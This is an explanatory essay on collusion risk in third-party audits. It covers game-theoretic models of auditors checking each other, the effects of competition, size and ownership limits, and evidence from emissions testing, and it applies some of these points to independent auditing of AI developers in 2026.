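# Mutual monitoring among competing auditors and the risk of collusion in independent audit

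## Independent audit, mutual monitoring and the forms of collusion

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a firm, and people other than the firm rely on the results. Investors rely on audits of company accounts, regulators on audits of factory emissions, and shops and their customers on inspections of food and timber. The firm usually picks and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. One proposed safeguard is mutual monitoring, which means any arrangement in which one auditor's work can expose another's failings. This safeguard can fail if auditors collude with a client or with each other, and it can fail without collusion if every auditor depends on the same clients for income.

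### The three parties and who pays

ICAEW's *three party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, distinguishes the responsible party (the audited firm), the users (the people who rely on the report) and the practitioner (the auditor). A companion guide, ICAEW's *The five elements*, adds that at least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party. So an engineer who measures a factory's emissions only for the factory manager is not conducting a third-party audit, however careful the measurements are.

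Outside users of an audit normally cannot repeat the examination, and they have no say in who carries it out. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a client-pays arrangement, found in markets from financial accounts to carbon offsets, in which the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. An auditor who wants to keep the business therefore has a reason to bias the findings in the client's favour. *The auditing game* (Ehrmann and Prinz, 2023) describes the auditor as an agent with two principals, the client and the public, and only the client can move its business to another auditor. Auditors also know, without being told, that a client may go shopping, that is, search for the auditor or rating agency that will give the most favourable result.

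*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks audits of AI systems by the auditor's independence. Self-review is the least independent, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then by a separate organisation that the audited party pays. In the most independent audits, someone other than the audited party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. According to the paper, the audited party still pays for most third-party audits of algorithms.

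The usual defence of client-pays is reputation. A report from an auditor whom nobody trusts is worth little to the client either, so a large audit firm should refuse to risk its name for any single customer. Ehrmann and Prinz accept that this may hold for the firm, but they doubt that it holds for the people inside it. The partner who runs an audit may live off one client, while the reputation belongs to everybody. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen fell apart in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its rivals and one ambitious smaller firm hired most of its partners and staff. Ehrmann and Prinz also list 84 large accounting scandals, and the auditors involved had reported only about 11% of them to the authorities. (That figure probably undersells auditors, since a fraud that an auditor stops early never grows into a scandal and never enters the list.)

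### What "collusion" can mean

In auditor-client collusion, an auditor withholds or softens a finding in return for money, future business or access. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) treats such side deals as coalitions inside an organisation and concludes that they can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and the information they pass on. The deal can come before or after the work. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from a payment to stop looking. Such a payment should be harder to prove, because the auditor has no finding to hide.

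A little arithmetic shows when a bargain over a known finding is possible. Suppose the client faces a penalty *F* if the auditor reports the truth, the auditor loses *L* if someone exposes a false report, and the chance of exposure is *q*. If exposure also brings the client its original penalty, a false report saves the client (1 − *q*)*F* on average and costs the auditor *qL*. Some bribe will suit both of them whenever

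(1 − *q*)*F* > *qL*.

If *F* = 100, *L* = 200 and *q* = 1/4, the client will pay up to 75 and the auditor will accept anything above 50, so they can agree on a bribe. Doubling the client's penalty, *F*, makes agreement easier, because the client will now pay up to 150 while the auditor's price is still 50. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) finds the same effect in a fuller model, where a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe he can offer and therefore the cost of preventing collusion. A heavier penalty may still deter the client from breaking the rule, which this calculation leaves out. Mutual monitoring is meant to raise the chance of exposure, *q*, which reduces what the client will pay and increases what the auditor will demand. With *F* back at 100 and *q* at 1/2, the client will pay no more than 50 and the auditor wants at least 100.

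Auditors can also collude with one another, whether or not the client takes part, by agreeing openly or tacitly on leniency, on fees, or on not exposing one another. An agreement on leniency harms the people who rely on the reports. It might be only a shared generous reading of a vague rule, which each auditor keeps to because a stricter reading would lose clients. An agreement on fees harms the clients first, and its effect on accuracy is less clear. Duflo and colleagues found that competition had pushed the price of some audits below the cost of taking the measurements, and they suggest that better-paid auditors may report more honestly because they have more to lose. Still, auditors who have learned to coordinate on price can use the same channel to coordinate on other things.

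Mutual monitoring itself creates the opportunity for forbearance, an agreement between auditors not to expose one another. If two auditors review each other's work, each can overlook the other's mistakes and expect the same in return, without exchanging money and perhaps without ever discussing it. Simply adding a second auditor is therefore not enough, since a third would have to watch the second, and a fourth the third. Kofman and Lawarree (1996) proposed avoiding this regress through rewards and punishments under which two supervisors control each other.

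Fee dependence is the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client or one small group of clients, and it requires no agreement between anyone. Ehrmann and Prinz describe how it affects a local partner whose entire business is one client. A deep audit takes more effort, which reduces his profit, and it might uncover something that would lose him the engagement. So he does a shallow audit that looks sound, and he has not lied because he has not found anything. They interpret the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in this way. EY, its auditor, maintained that management had deceived it and that it had no chance of detecting the fraud. But the lead investigator at KPMG, a rival that carried out a special audit of Wirecard, told a parliamentary committee that his team had used standard audit steps, such as obtaining confirmations from third parties, and no fundamental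 forensic methods. One case cannot establish what the partners were thinking, but this one fits shallow auditing at least as well as it fits a bribe.

The same pressure can arise without a fee. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes no payment from AI companies. Yet according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive for "a cordial relationship" with them. A regulator who looks for secret payments or incriminating messages will find none in such a case. A second auditor can help, provided its income and access come from somewhere else.

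Two auditors may also agree on a wrong answer because they share a blind spot. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* makes this point about an AI system and an AI auditor built on the same model, but it also applies to human auditors with the same training and checklist. If each of two auditors misses a fault 20% of the time, and their misses are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss it 12% of the time. These shared errors look just like collusion to an outsider, but punishing the auditors will do little to prevent them.

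### The forms of mutual monitoring

Six arrangements recur, and a regulator can combine them.

- In parallel audits, two auditors examine the same firm separately and each issues a report. Two rating agencies may grade the same bond, for example, and an investor can compare the grades.
- In a joint audit, two separate firms share the work and sign one opinion, as the auditors of large French companies do.
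- In a back-check, a second body repeats a measurement in order to test the first auditor's report. In the experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, a technical agency made unannounced visits to a sample of factories and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- Rotation can serve the purpose if the successor sees the predecessor's work. A company's new auditor starts from the closing balances that the old one approved, and may have to answer for any error that it lets stand.
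- In peer review, one audit firm inspects another's work, for instance by opening a sample of its files and reporting whether it followed professional standards.
- With open files, rivals may examine the evidence behind an audit. A bond issuer might give every rating agency the data that it gave to the agency it hired, so that any of them can publish a different grade.

These arrangements create different opportunities for leniency. The agency that remeasured pollution in Gujarat had no reason to fear that the auditors would one day remeasure its own work. Peer reviewers in a small profession do have reason to fear being reviewed in turn by the firms they review. Successors under rotation face a similar risk if there are only a few audit firms, because the firm that takes over one client may be handing another client to the rival it has just replaced. The timing of the checks also differs.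 Parallel auditors can contradict each other before anyone acts on either report, whereas a successor may arrive years after the damage. Joint auditors see each other's work early, but they sign a single opinion, so readers may never learn that they disagreed.

### Limits on size and ownership

A size limit caps an auditor's market share, its number of clients, or its income from any one client. People tend to discuss these limits together, though they address different concerns.

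A cap on market share keeps enough auditors in business that a regulator can realistically close one of them. Ehrmann and Prinz point out that in a market with a handful of large audit firms, the bankruptcy of one reduces clients' choice, while its experienced staff remain in demand elsewhere, so the threat of bankruptcy deters firms much less.

A cap on the number of clients is meant to stop auditors from selling more audits than they can properly carry out. Gujarat limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and also barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running. Auditors there filed false readings on a large scale while both rules were in force, so the rules were not enough to ensure honest reports.

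A cap on the share of income an auditor may earn from one client directly limits fee dependence, but its effect depends on which income the regulator counts. The consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to evaluate Anthropic's AI from inside the company, also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms, NPR reported. A cap that counted only evaluation fees would miss that relationship. A cap based on the whole firm's income would also miss the partner Ehrmann and Prinz describe, who depends on a single client that provides a negligible share of his firm's income. An auditor with no other income that may take at most 15% from any one client also needs at least seven clients. A rule against having many clients, or a shortage of firms to audit, can make this impossible.

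An ownership limit caps the stake that one owner may hold in an auditor. The most relevant here are limits on owning stakes in competing auditors, since an owner of two rivals gains little when one exposes the other, and limits on owning stakes in both an auditor and its client, since such an owner profits from a favorable report even if it is false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a related rule for AI, under which auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. It also recommends cooling-off periods for staff who move between the two and restrictions on other services.

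Ownership rules leave an obvious gap for nonprofit auditors, which have funders and boards instead of shareholders. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that many AI evaluators grew with money from the same philanthropic movement, effective altruism, and that the same people sit on several of their boards. These ties do not prove that anyone has softened a finding, but they would matter a good deal in a scheme that relied on these organisations to expose one another.

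### Why the question became pressing for AI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 leading AI developers and the White House endorsed outside auditors before anyone had settled who would pay them. On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it also does not define independence or set rules for conflicts of interest. She has a stake in the matter because she runs a company that sells AI assessments, but the accord does omit both. In Congress, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had already proposed national standards for independent audits in July, according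 to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the company for setting different terms of access for each. On 26 November Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) listed the licensing and payment of auditors among the open questions for the next Congress.

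## How two auditors can be made to check each other

The bargain between a client and its auditor depends on *q*, the chance that someone exposes a false report. If that person is another auditor, *q* is not fixed, because the client can try to bribe the second auditor too. Economists study this problem with three-level models, in which a principal wants the truth, an agent has something to hide, and a supervisor between them can discover it. In an audit, the agent is the client, the supervisor is the auditor, and the principal is whoever acts for the people who rely on the report, such as a regulator.

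### The trouble with a single auditor

Tirole set out the three-level model in 1985 and published it in a journal the following year. He illustrated it with a factory in which a worker makes parts and a production engineer tests a sample of them, while the owner sees only that the parts arrive. If the owner can also see every payment, he can get honest reports cheaply. A fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to lie, and the owner can cut the worker's pay for each fault. But if the worker can pay the engineer in secret, any penalty for faults means both can gain from a clean report. The engineer is then worthless to the owner at any wage, though Tirole presented this as an extreme case. If the owner later learns something about the quality of the parts, for instance from customers' complaints, he can tie the engineer's pay to it and get some use out of the reports.

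Accounting researchers were working on the same problem. In 1987 Baiman, Evans and Noel modelled an auditor who may not make the effort to investigate, and in 1991 Baiman, Evans and Nagarajan studied side deals between the auditor and the client in *Collusion In Auditing*. *Maintaining Auditor Independence*, from the same period, describes a simple mechanism that prevents collusion in a standard model of an owner, a manager and one auditor. The mechanism works if the manager and the auditor each reject any choice that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other does, and each expects the other to do the same.

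A cruder remedy is to outbid the client. Suppose the client gains π if the truth stays hidden. It will pay the auditor up to π for a clean report, so the principal has to offer π for an honest one. The principal then recovers π from the client and hands all of it to the auditor, so the audit saves no money. In their 1993 model, Kofman and Lawarrée instead had the principal sometimes send a costly outside auditor who never takes bribes. In later work, they assumed that every available auditor can be bribed.

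### The two-auditor game

In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), the principal sends two auditors to the same client at the same time. Both learn the truth without error and obtain evidence of it. The client offers each a bribe *B* for a clean report, and the auditors report simultaneously. If the reports agree, the principal pays nothing beyond the ordinary fee. If they differ, the auditor who told the truth produces the evidence and receives a reward *R*, while the liar keeps the bribe but suffers a punishment *P*.

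The table below gives the auditors' payoffs, with auditor 1's first in each cell. It omits the ordinary fee, which is the same in every case.

| | Auditor 2 tells the truth | Auditor 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor 1 tells the truth** | 0, 0 | *R*, *B* − *P* |
| **Auditor 1 lies** | *B* − *P*, *R* | *B*, *B* |

Take auditor 1's point of view. If auditor 2 tells the truth, honesty pays 0 and lying pays *B* − *P*, so auditor 1 has no reason to lie when *P* is at least *B*. If auditor 2 lies, joining in pays *B* and exposing the lie pays *R*, so auditor 1 prefers the truth when *R* exceeds *B*. When both conditions hold, honesty is the best choice whatever the other auditor does, and since auditor 2 is in the same position, two honest reports are the only equilibrium. (If *P* exactly equals *B*, an auditor with an honest colleague is indifferent between lying and not, so in practice the punishment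 should be slightly larger than the bribe.)

The client's own finances limit the size of the bribe. It has to buy both auditors, because one honest report is enough to expose it, and it will not spend more than π in total. Equal bribes therefore cannot exceed π/2 each. With π = 100, *P* = 60 and *R* = 60, the client can offer at most 50 to each auditor, and the table becomes:

| | Auditor 2 tells the truth | Auditor 2 lies |
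|---|---|---|
| **Auditor 1 tells the truth** | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
| **Auditor 1 lies** | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

An auditor is 10 better off telling the truth than lying, whether or not the other auditor lies. Splitting the money unevenly doesn't help the client either, because each auditor needs at least 60 to go along with the other's lie. The client would have to pay at least 120 for silence that is worth only 100 to it.

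This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each follow their own interests and reach a result that is worse for both. The auditors would each earn 50 if they both lied, but they each end up with 0.

The scheme is also cheap. A principal with one auditor had to pay a reward of 100. With two, the reward need only be a little over 50, and the principal never pays it, because both auditors tell the truth and neither has a lie to expose. The only extra cost is the second auditor's fee. The saving depends on offering the reward only for exposing a colleague's false report, and not for an ordinary damaging finding.

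### Sending the second auditor only sometimes

Kofman and Lawarrée wondered why such an efficient device is not more common, and suspected that the reason was the cost of doing every audit twice. The natural way to save money is to send a second auditor only some of the time and raise *P*, the penalty for lying. If a higher speeding fine can make up for a shortage of traffic police, a higher *P* ought to make up for a shortage of second auditors.

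In this version the principal sends one auditor. If he reports a problem, the principal doesn't send another. If he gives the client a clean report, the principal sends a second auditor with probability *s*, and tells him with probability *t* that he is the second. (The paper calls these probabilities γ and ξ.) The first auditor never learns his position. The principal also keeps the reward *R* no larger than π, since a larger reward would let a client and an auditor stage a deception and share the profit.

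Suppose *t* = 0, so that no auditor learns whether he is first or second, and let π = 100, *s* = 0.5, *R* = 85 and *P* = 220. Consider an auditor who expects his colleagues to take bribes. There is one second visit for every two first visits, so he has a one in three chance of being second. If he is second, his predecessor has already lied, and he can collect 85 by reporting it. Refusing the bribe is therefore worth 85/3, or about 28. The client expects to pay 1.5 bribes, so it can afford about 67 for each. Any bribe between 28 and 67 suits both the client and the auditors.

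The punishment of 220 does not enter that calculation, because if every auditor takes the bribe, no auditor exposes another and nobody is punished. Even an infinite *P* would make no difference. In general, the auditor wants at least *sR*/(1 + *s*) and the client will pay up to π/(1 + *s*), so the principal can prevent the bribe only if *sR* exceeds π. That is impossible when *s* is at most 1 and *R* is at most π.

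The same rules also allow an honest equilibrium. If auditors expect each other to refuse bribes, an auditor who takes one faces an expected punishment of *sP* = 110, which is more than the client could pay. But the client and the auditors all do better in the corrupt equilibrium, so a principal cannot count on the honest one.

Telling the second auditor every time (*t* = 1) fails for a different reason. He knows that the first auditor lied, so he demands a bribe of 85. The first auditor knows that the client will bribe the second, so he is in no danger and will lie for almost nothing. The client keeps about 15 if the second auditor comes and nearly 100 if he doesn't.

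The solution is to give the second auditor the information only sometimes, without letting the client know whether he has it. With *s* and *t* both at 0.5, the client loses money on each of its three options.

- It can offer everyone the same modest bribe and hope that any second auditor is uninformed. An auditor who has heard nothing is now first with probability 0.8. Refusing is worth 0.2 × 85 = 17. Accepting carries a 0.2 chance of punishment (0.8 that he is first, times 0.25 that an informed colleague follows), which costs 0.2 × 220 = 44 on average. He therefore wants at least 61. The client keeps its 100 only three times in four and pays 1.25 bribes on average, so it can afford no more than 75/1.25 = 60.
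- It can offer everyone 85, enough to satisfy even an informed second auditor. This costs 1.5 × 85 = 127.5.
- It can pay the first auditor less and the second 85. Then the size of the bribe reveals an auditor's position, and the client is tempted to cheat by offering the second auditor the smaller bribe as if he were the first. Paying the full 85 leaves it with 15, while the trick leaves it with 100 minus the small bribe, half the time. Only a first bribe of at least 70 removes the temptation. The client would then pay 70 + 0.5 × 85 = 112.5.

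Proposition 4 of the paper states these conditions in general form. To prevent collusion, *R* must exceed each of three quantities:

π/(1 + *s* − *st*), π/(1 + *s*) and [π − (π + *P*)*st*]/[*s*(1 − *t*)].

For the numbers above these are 80, about 67 and 80, so a reward of 85 is enough.

The punishment has to exceed 215 at a reward of 85, and 200 even at the maximum reward of 100. For the same client, a punishment of only a little over 50 was enough when both auditors always came. So the principal avoids half of the second audits that would follow clean reports, but needs a punishment about four times as severe. The remaining second audits are all of clients with nothing to hide, because the first auditor now exposes those with something to hide.

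Kofman and Lawarrée call their impossibility result a knife-edge because it no longer holds once the reward may exceed π. Their proofs also cover only equilibria in which auditors either always or never take the bribe. The useful lesson seems to be that what an auditor knows about his position can matter as much as the size of the penalty.

### Evidence, and a principal with money and powers

Both versions assume that an honest auditor can prove what he found and that falsifying a report requires the client's cooperation, which prevents an auditor from framing a client. Without the second assumption, *R* would reward auditors for inventing violations. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler 2000) shows that, in a model with only one supervisor, who watches an agent's effort, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the report consists of hard information.

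Under the prisoner's dilemma scheme, auditors can be punished for honest mistakes. If two honest auditors each independently miss a fault 20% of the time, they will disagree about it in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases. A principal that treats every disagreement as proof of a bribe would punish an honest auditor in each of those cases. If it punishes only when it can also show intent, the effective punishment for liars shrinks. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, similarly note that comparing monitors' reports loses its appeal when the monitors observe independent signals.

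The model also needs a principal that chooses the auditors, pays the reward and imposes the punishment. When the client pays for the audit, it also chooses the auditor, and usually nobody offers a reward for exposing a rival. Kofman and Lawarrée consider punishments ranging from loss of face to imprisonment, which can be imposed even on an auditor who doesn't have enough money to pay a fine. Auditors must also believe that the principal will keep sending people to check. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that when a principal cannot commit itself to auditing, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless to it, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud.

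A bigger difficulty under client-pays is that the bribe may cost the client nothing. *Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu 1994) analyses auditors who conceal bad news without any side payment, because they earn more from the engagement than they could elsewhere and hope to keep it. This works only if the client's threat of dismissal is credible and shareholders do not take a dismissal as a sign that something is wrong. The prisoner's dilemma scheme relied on bribes coming out of π, which limited them to π/2 each. Future fees do not come out of π, since the client has to pay somebody for its audits anyway. If each auditor expects a profit of 20 a year from the client for ten years, the effective bribe is 200 before discounting, and a reward of 100 or less will not outweigh it.

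Acemoglu concludes that a flat fee combined with the threat of lawsuits controls such auditors better than bonuses do, because a bonus adds to the income they are afraid of losing. In his model, an auditor's behavior can also depend on what other auditors will do, because the client's threat of dismissal is credible only under certain expectations about them. The same market can therefore settle into either honest or lenient reporting. A regulator that punishes one lenient auditor may achieve little if the client can expect leniency from the next one.

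### Auditors who talk, and auditors who meet again

In a footnote, Kofman and Lawarrée warn that the principal must prevent the two auditors from communicating, and that collusion becomes more likely if they play the game repeatedly. They consider the ban reasonable where the principal has a very large pool of supervisors, as a government or a large corporation does. A pool of four audit firms does not meet that condition.

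An enforceable promise between the auditors would change the payoffs, though talk alone would not. In the example with *P* = 60 and *R* = 60, two silent auditors earn 100 together, while exposure leaves them with 60 − 10 = 50. Auditors who could share their income, as two with the same owner nearly can, would never choose exposure.

Repetition can replace the enforceable promise. Kofman and Lawarrée do not calculate how much of it is necessary, but a standard argument applied to their payoffs gives an answer. Let δ be the discount factor, that is, the value an auditor puts today on receiving one unit of income at the next encounter. Suppose that each auditor stays silent as long as the other has, and tells the truth forever after a betrayal. Permanent silence is worth

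*B* + δ*B* + δ²*B* + … = *B*/(1 − δ).

Betrayal brings *R* once and nothing afterwards. Silence therefore holds if *B*/(1 − δ) is at least *R*, which means

δ ≥ 1 − *B*/*R*.

With *B* = 50 and *R* = 60, the threshold is about 0.17. Almost any two firms that expect to work together again will be more patient than that. A bribe of 50 leaves the client with no profit. If the bribe is 40, the client keeps 20 and the threshold is still only 0.33. Raising the reward to its limit of 100 raises the threshold for a bribe of 50 to 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the reward would have to exceed 500, five times what the client had to hide, for either firm to report the client with the same bribe.

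Once again *P* has dropped out, because silent auditors never suffer it. That makes punishment look more useless than it probably is. A discount factor above the threshold means only that silence is possible, and each auditor still has to trust the other to keep to it. *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* makes this argument for repeated games in general. It proposes a higher threshold as a better guide to the likelihood of cooperation, one which also depends on what a player gets when the other side defects. Take an auditor who thinks it equally likely that his colleague will stay silent or tell the truth. For him, silence pays only if

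δ ≥ 1 − *B*/(*R* + *P* − *B*).

This gives 0.29 with a punishment of 60, and 0.78 with a punishment of 220. So a heavy punishment can discourage auditors who are unsure of each other, though it has little effect on a pair with a long history of mutual silence.

Drawing the pairs at random from a pool deters collusion only if the pool is large enough. Suppose δ is 0.9, every client offers 50, the reward is 60, and an auditor who betrays a colleague loses the cooperation of that colleague only. Auditors can then sustain silence in pools of up to 46. With a reward of 100, they can do so only in pools of up to ten, so it helps to combine a large pool with a large reward. Tirole reached the same practical conclusion by arguing that long relationships help people enforce side deals. He saw this as one reason for the existence of consulting firms and of independent, mobile corps of civil servants.

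### Dividing the information

A government can give two monitors different facts instead of giving them the same facts and comparing their reports. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting tasks and monitoring technologies among several self-interested regulators can limit capture, in which the regulated firm wins regulators over to its side. Hiriart and colleagues explain that separating the regulators leaves each without some information that matters to the firm, which makes it harder for a regulator to strike an efficient side deal.

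As a much simplified example, suppose that a regulator's silence is worth 100 to a firm if another regulator has found nothing, and only 40 if the other has found something. A single regulator who sees everything knows which case applies, and can demand up to 100 when silence is worth that much. A regulator who sees only half of the information doesn't know which case applies, and can demand no more than 40 if it wants the firm to agree in either case. The government then needs to offer this regulator only a little over 40 to keep it honest.

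Laffont and Martimort claim the result only for "safe" side deals, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. In the example, a regulator who is willing to risk a refusal might demand 100 instead. This pays more on average than a sure 40 whenever the chance of high stakes is above 40%, and the government's saving disappears. Restricting the result to safe deals is reasonable if a refused demand is dangerous, say because the firm could report it. It is less convincing where regulators can hint at what they want and deny it afterwards.

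In a model by Hiriart and colleagues, one monitor inspects a risky firm before any accident and another investigates after one. They assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to transfer. An agency that does both jobs can spread its bribes over many occasions and keep each one small. A separate inspector has fewer occasions, and both he and the firm risk being caught by a later investigator. Separation therefore works better in the model, and it also leads to more investigations after accidents, because preventing capture costs less. Canada made a similar change when it created an independent Canadian Aviation Safety Board. Until then, the Department of Transport had set the safety standards, licensed the carriers, run airports and analysed the failures in its own system. Hiriart and colleagues question the opposite change at the American Department of Energy, which merged its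 offices for safety policy and safety oversight.

Adding monitors can also increase the number of bribes a firm pays. Hiriart and colleagues cite a 1993 model by Shleifer and Vishny in which several officials control the same firm, each sets his own price, and the firm pays too many of them. They object that the model takes the sums at stake as given and ignores how a government could respond. Their objection seems right for a government with working institutions. The 1993 model looks more relevant where a firm needs every monitor's signature and nobody punishes extortion.

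### When tolerating some collusion is cheaper

All of these schemes try to eliminate collusion. In their other 1996 paper, *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the principal should always try to. They assume that some auditors are honest and others are not, and that the principal cannot tell them apart. To stop the dishonest ones from taking bribes, the principal has to reward every auditor who reports a problem, including those who would have reported it anyway. Without a reward, the dishonest auditors sell clean reports, which makes the punishment less of a deterrent to managers. Either policy can be cheaper, but allowing collusion is always optimal when the punishment is high enough.

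Suppose, for illustration, that nine auditors in ten refuse all bribes and that a reward of 50 per report would keep the tenth honest. For every 100 problems, the principal pays 5,000 in rewards and gains ten reports it would otherwise have lost, or 500 per extra report. Without rewards, a manager who breaks the rules still has a 90% chance of facing an honest auditor, so a punishment of 200 gives him an expected loss of at least 180. If an expected loss of 150 is enough to deter him, the rewards achieve nothing.

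The argument is weaker where the principal can afford two auditors and both can prove what they found, because the prisoner's dilemma scheme makes honest reporting possible with rewards that the principal never has to pay. The argument also takes the point of view of a principal who loses money when a manager misbehaves. A false report on a dam or a drug harms people outside the contract, and a regulator acting for them could reasonably pay 500 for each report that a company's owner would do without.

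## How competition, size limits and ownership limits change an auditor's incentives

When no principal rewards or punishes auditors, their main reason to be honest is the business they would lose if their leniency were discovered. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that a large auditor has more business to lose than a small one. If she is right, rules that keep auditors small weaken their incentive to be honest.

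### What an auditor with many clients has to lose

Auditing a new client is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the company works. A client that changes auditors has to go through this again, so the existing auditor can charge somewhat more than its costs in later years. The auditor loses this profit if the client leaves, which gives the client leverage. But the auditor makes similar profits on its other clients, and they may leave too if they learn that it issued a misleading report. DeAngelo argues that these profits act as a bond, which the auditor forfeits if someone catches it cheating.

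Suppose that an auditor has *n* clients, each worth the same future profit *v*. One of them demands a clean report that it doesn't deserve, and will leave if the auditor refuses. Refusal leaves the auditor with (*n* − 1)*v*. If it gives in, it keeps all *n* clients unless someone exposes the false report, which happens with probability *q* and costs it everything. Giving in is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*nv* on average, and it pays whenever

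(1 − *q*)*n* > *n* − 1, or *q* < 1/*n*.

With a 5% chance of detection, an auditor with ten clients expects 9.5*v* from giving in and 9*v* from refusing, so it gives in. An auditor with 40 clients expects 38*v* from giving in and 39*v* from refusing, so it refuses. The two choices are worth the same at 20 clients, so the auditor needs more than 20 to stay honest.

A cap on the number of clients works against this. With a cap of 15 clients, the chance of detection has to exceed 6.7%, and with a cap of five it has to exceed 20%. A cap can also make audits less thorough. *Fixed Costs, Audit Production, and Audit Markets* models spending that serves all of an auditor's clients at once, so the best levels of spending and assurance depend on the number of clients. For example, a testing tool that costs 600 comes to 20 per client for an auditor with 30 clients, but 60 per client for an auditor with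 ten, who might do without it.

The condition does not depend on the profit per client, *v*, because higher fees increase the auditor's losses from exposure and from the difficult client's departure in the same proportion. Acemoglu's warning about bonuses is based on similar reasoning.

An auditor has less reason to be strict with a very large client. If a client provides a share *w* of the auditor's total profit, giving in to it is profitable whenever the chance of detection, *q*, is below *w*. Suppose an auditor has 100 clients, one of which provides 30% of its profit and the rest about 0.7% each. A 1% chance of detection is enough to keep it strict with the small clients, but it will give in to the large one unless the chance is above 30%. By the same rule, if a regulator lets one client provide up to 15% of an auditor's income, the chance of detection must be at least 15% to keep the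 auditor strict. For the local partner whom Ehrmann and Prinz describe, whose entire business is one client, *w* is 1 and giving in is profitable unless detection is certain.

However, research cited by Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) found that auditors report more conservatively when a client is large relative to the office that audits it. Perhaps investors and regulators watch important companies more closely, so that *q* rises along with *w*. The same research found that larger offices are more likely to warn that a client may go out of business. This fits DeAngelo's prediction, although it could also be because larger offices have more expertise.

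Her argument has two other weak points. First, she assumes that exposure drives away all the other clients, yet Ehrmann and Prinz report that EY gained important audit clients in 2021, after the Wirecard scandal. If an exposed auditor loses the dishonest client and only a quarter of the others, it needs more than 77 clients to stay honest when the chance of detection is 5%. Second, she assumes that only one client asks for leniency. If 12 of an auditor's 30 clients insist on it, refusing them all leaves 18. Giving in to one of them leaves 19 clients if the auditor isn't caught and none if it is, an average of 18.05, so the auditor gives in. Its honesty therefore depends on how many clients would stay with a strict auditor, which may be far fewer than it has.

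### When competition makes inspectors lenient

A client can credibly threaten to leave only if it has somewhere else to go. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013) studied how much this matters in New York State, where private garages test cars for compliance with emissions rules. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most garages also did repairs, which were worth far more. Service and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, cost an estimated $2,200 a year. A driver whose car failed the test was 11% less likely to return to that garage the following year.

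Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million computerised tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. Overall, 93% of cars passed. They estimated how this pass rate changed with each additional rival, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year.

| Tests | Change in pass rate per additional rival, in percentage points |
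|---|---|
| All tests | +0.089 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.254 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Established facilities | +0.073 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.293 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | no significant change |

The differences between the groups are more persuasive than the overall figure. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase these codes, but that also resets several indicators that recover only after a good deal of driving. A garage could accept two unset indicators on cars up to model year 2000 and only one on newer cars, so cheating was easier on the older cars. Additional rivals raised the pass rate only for the older cars. Owners of luxury cars, who are less inclined to switch garages, got no extra leniency. The 442 facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police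 departments and electricity companies, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours.

New garages responded most strongly to competition. With no rival nearby, their pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than that of established garages. Each additional rival raised their pass rate by 0.22 points relative to established garages, so with five rivals the new garages were more lenient.

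Each additional rival raises the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so roughly one in a hundred cars that would have failed passes instead. The first rival seems to matter about three times as much as the average one. Bennett and colleagues calculate that at least 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. Competition still looks like the smaller part of the problem, because even a garage with no rivals nearby may pass cars falsely to keep its customers. Earlier studies, mostly of an older tailpipe test, estimated that garages falsely pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. With a recorded failure rate of 7%, that would mean between 1.75% and 7% of all cars pass falsely.

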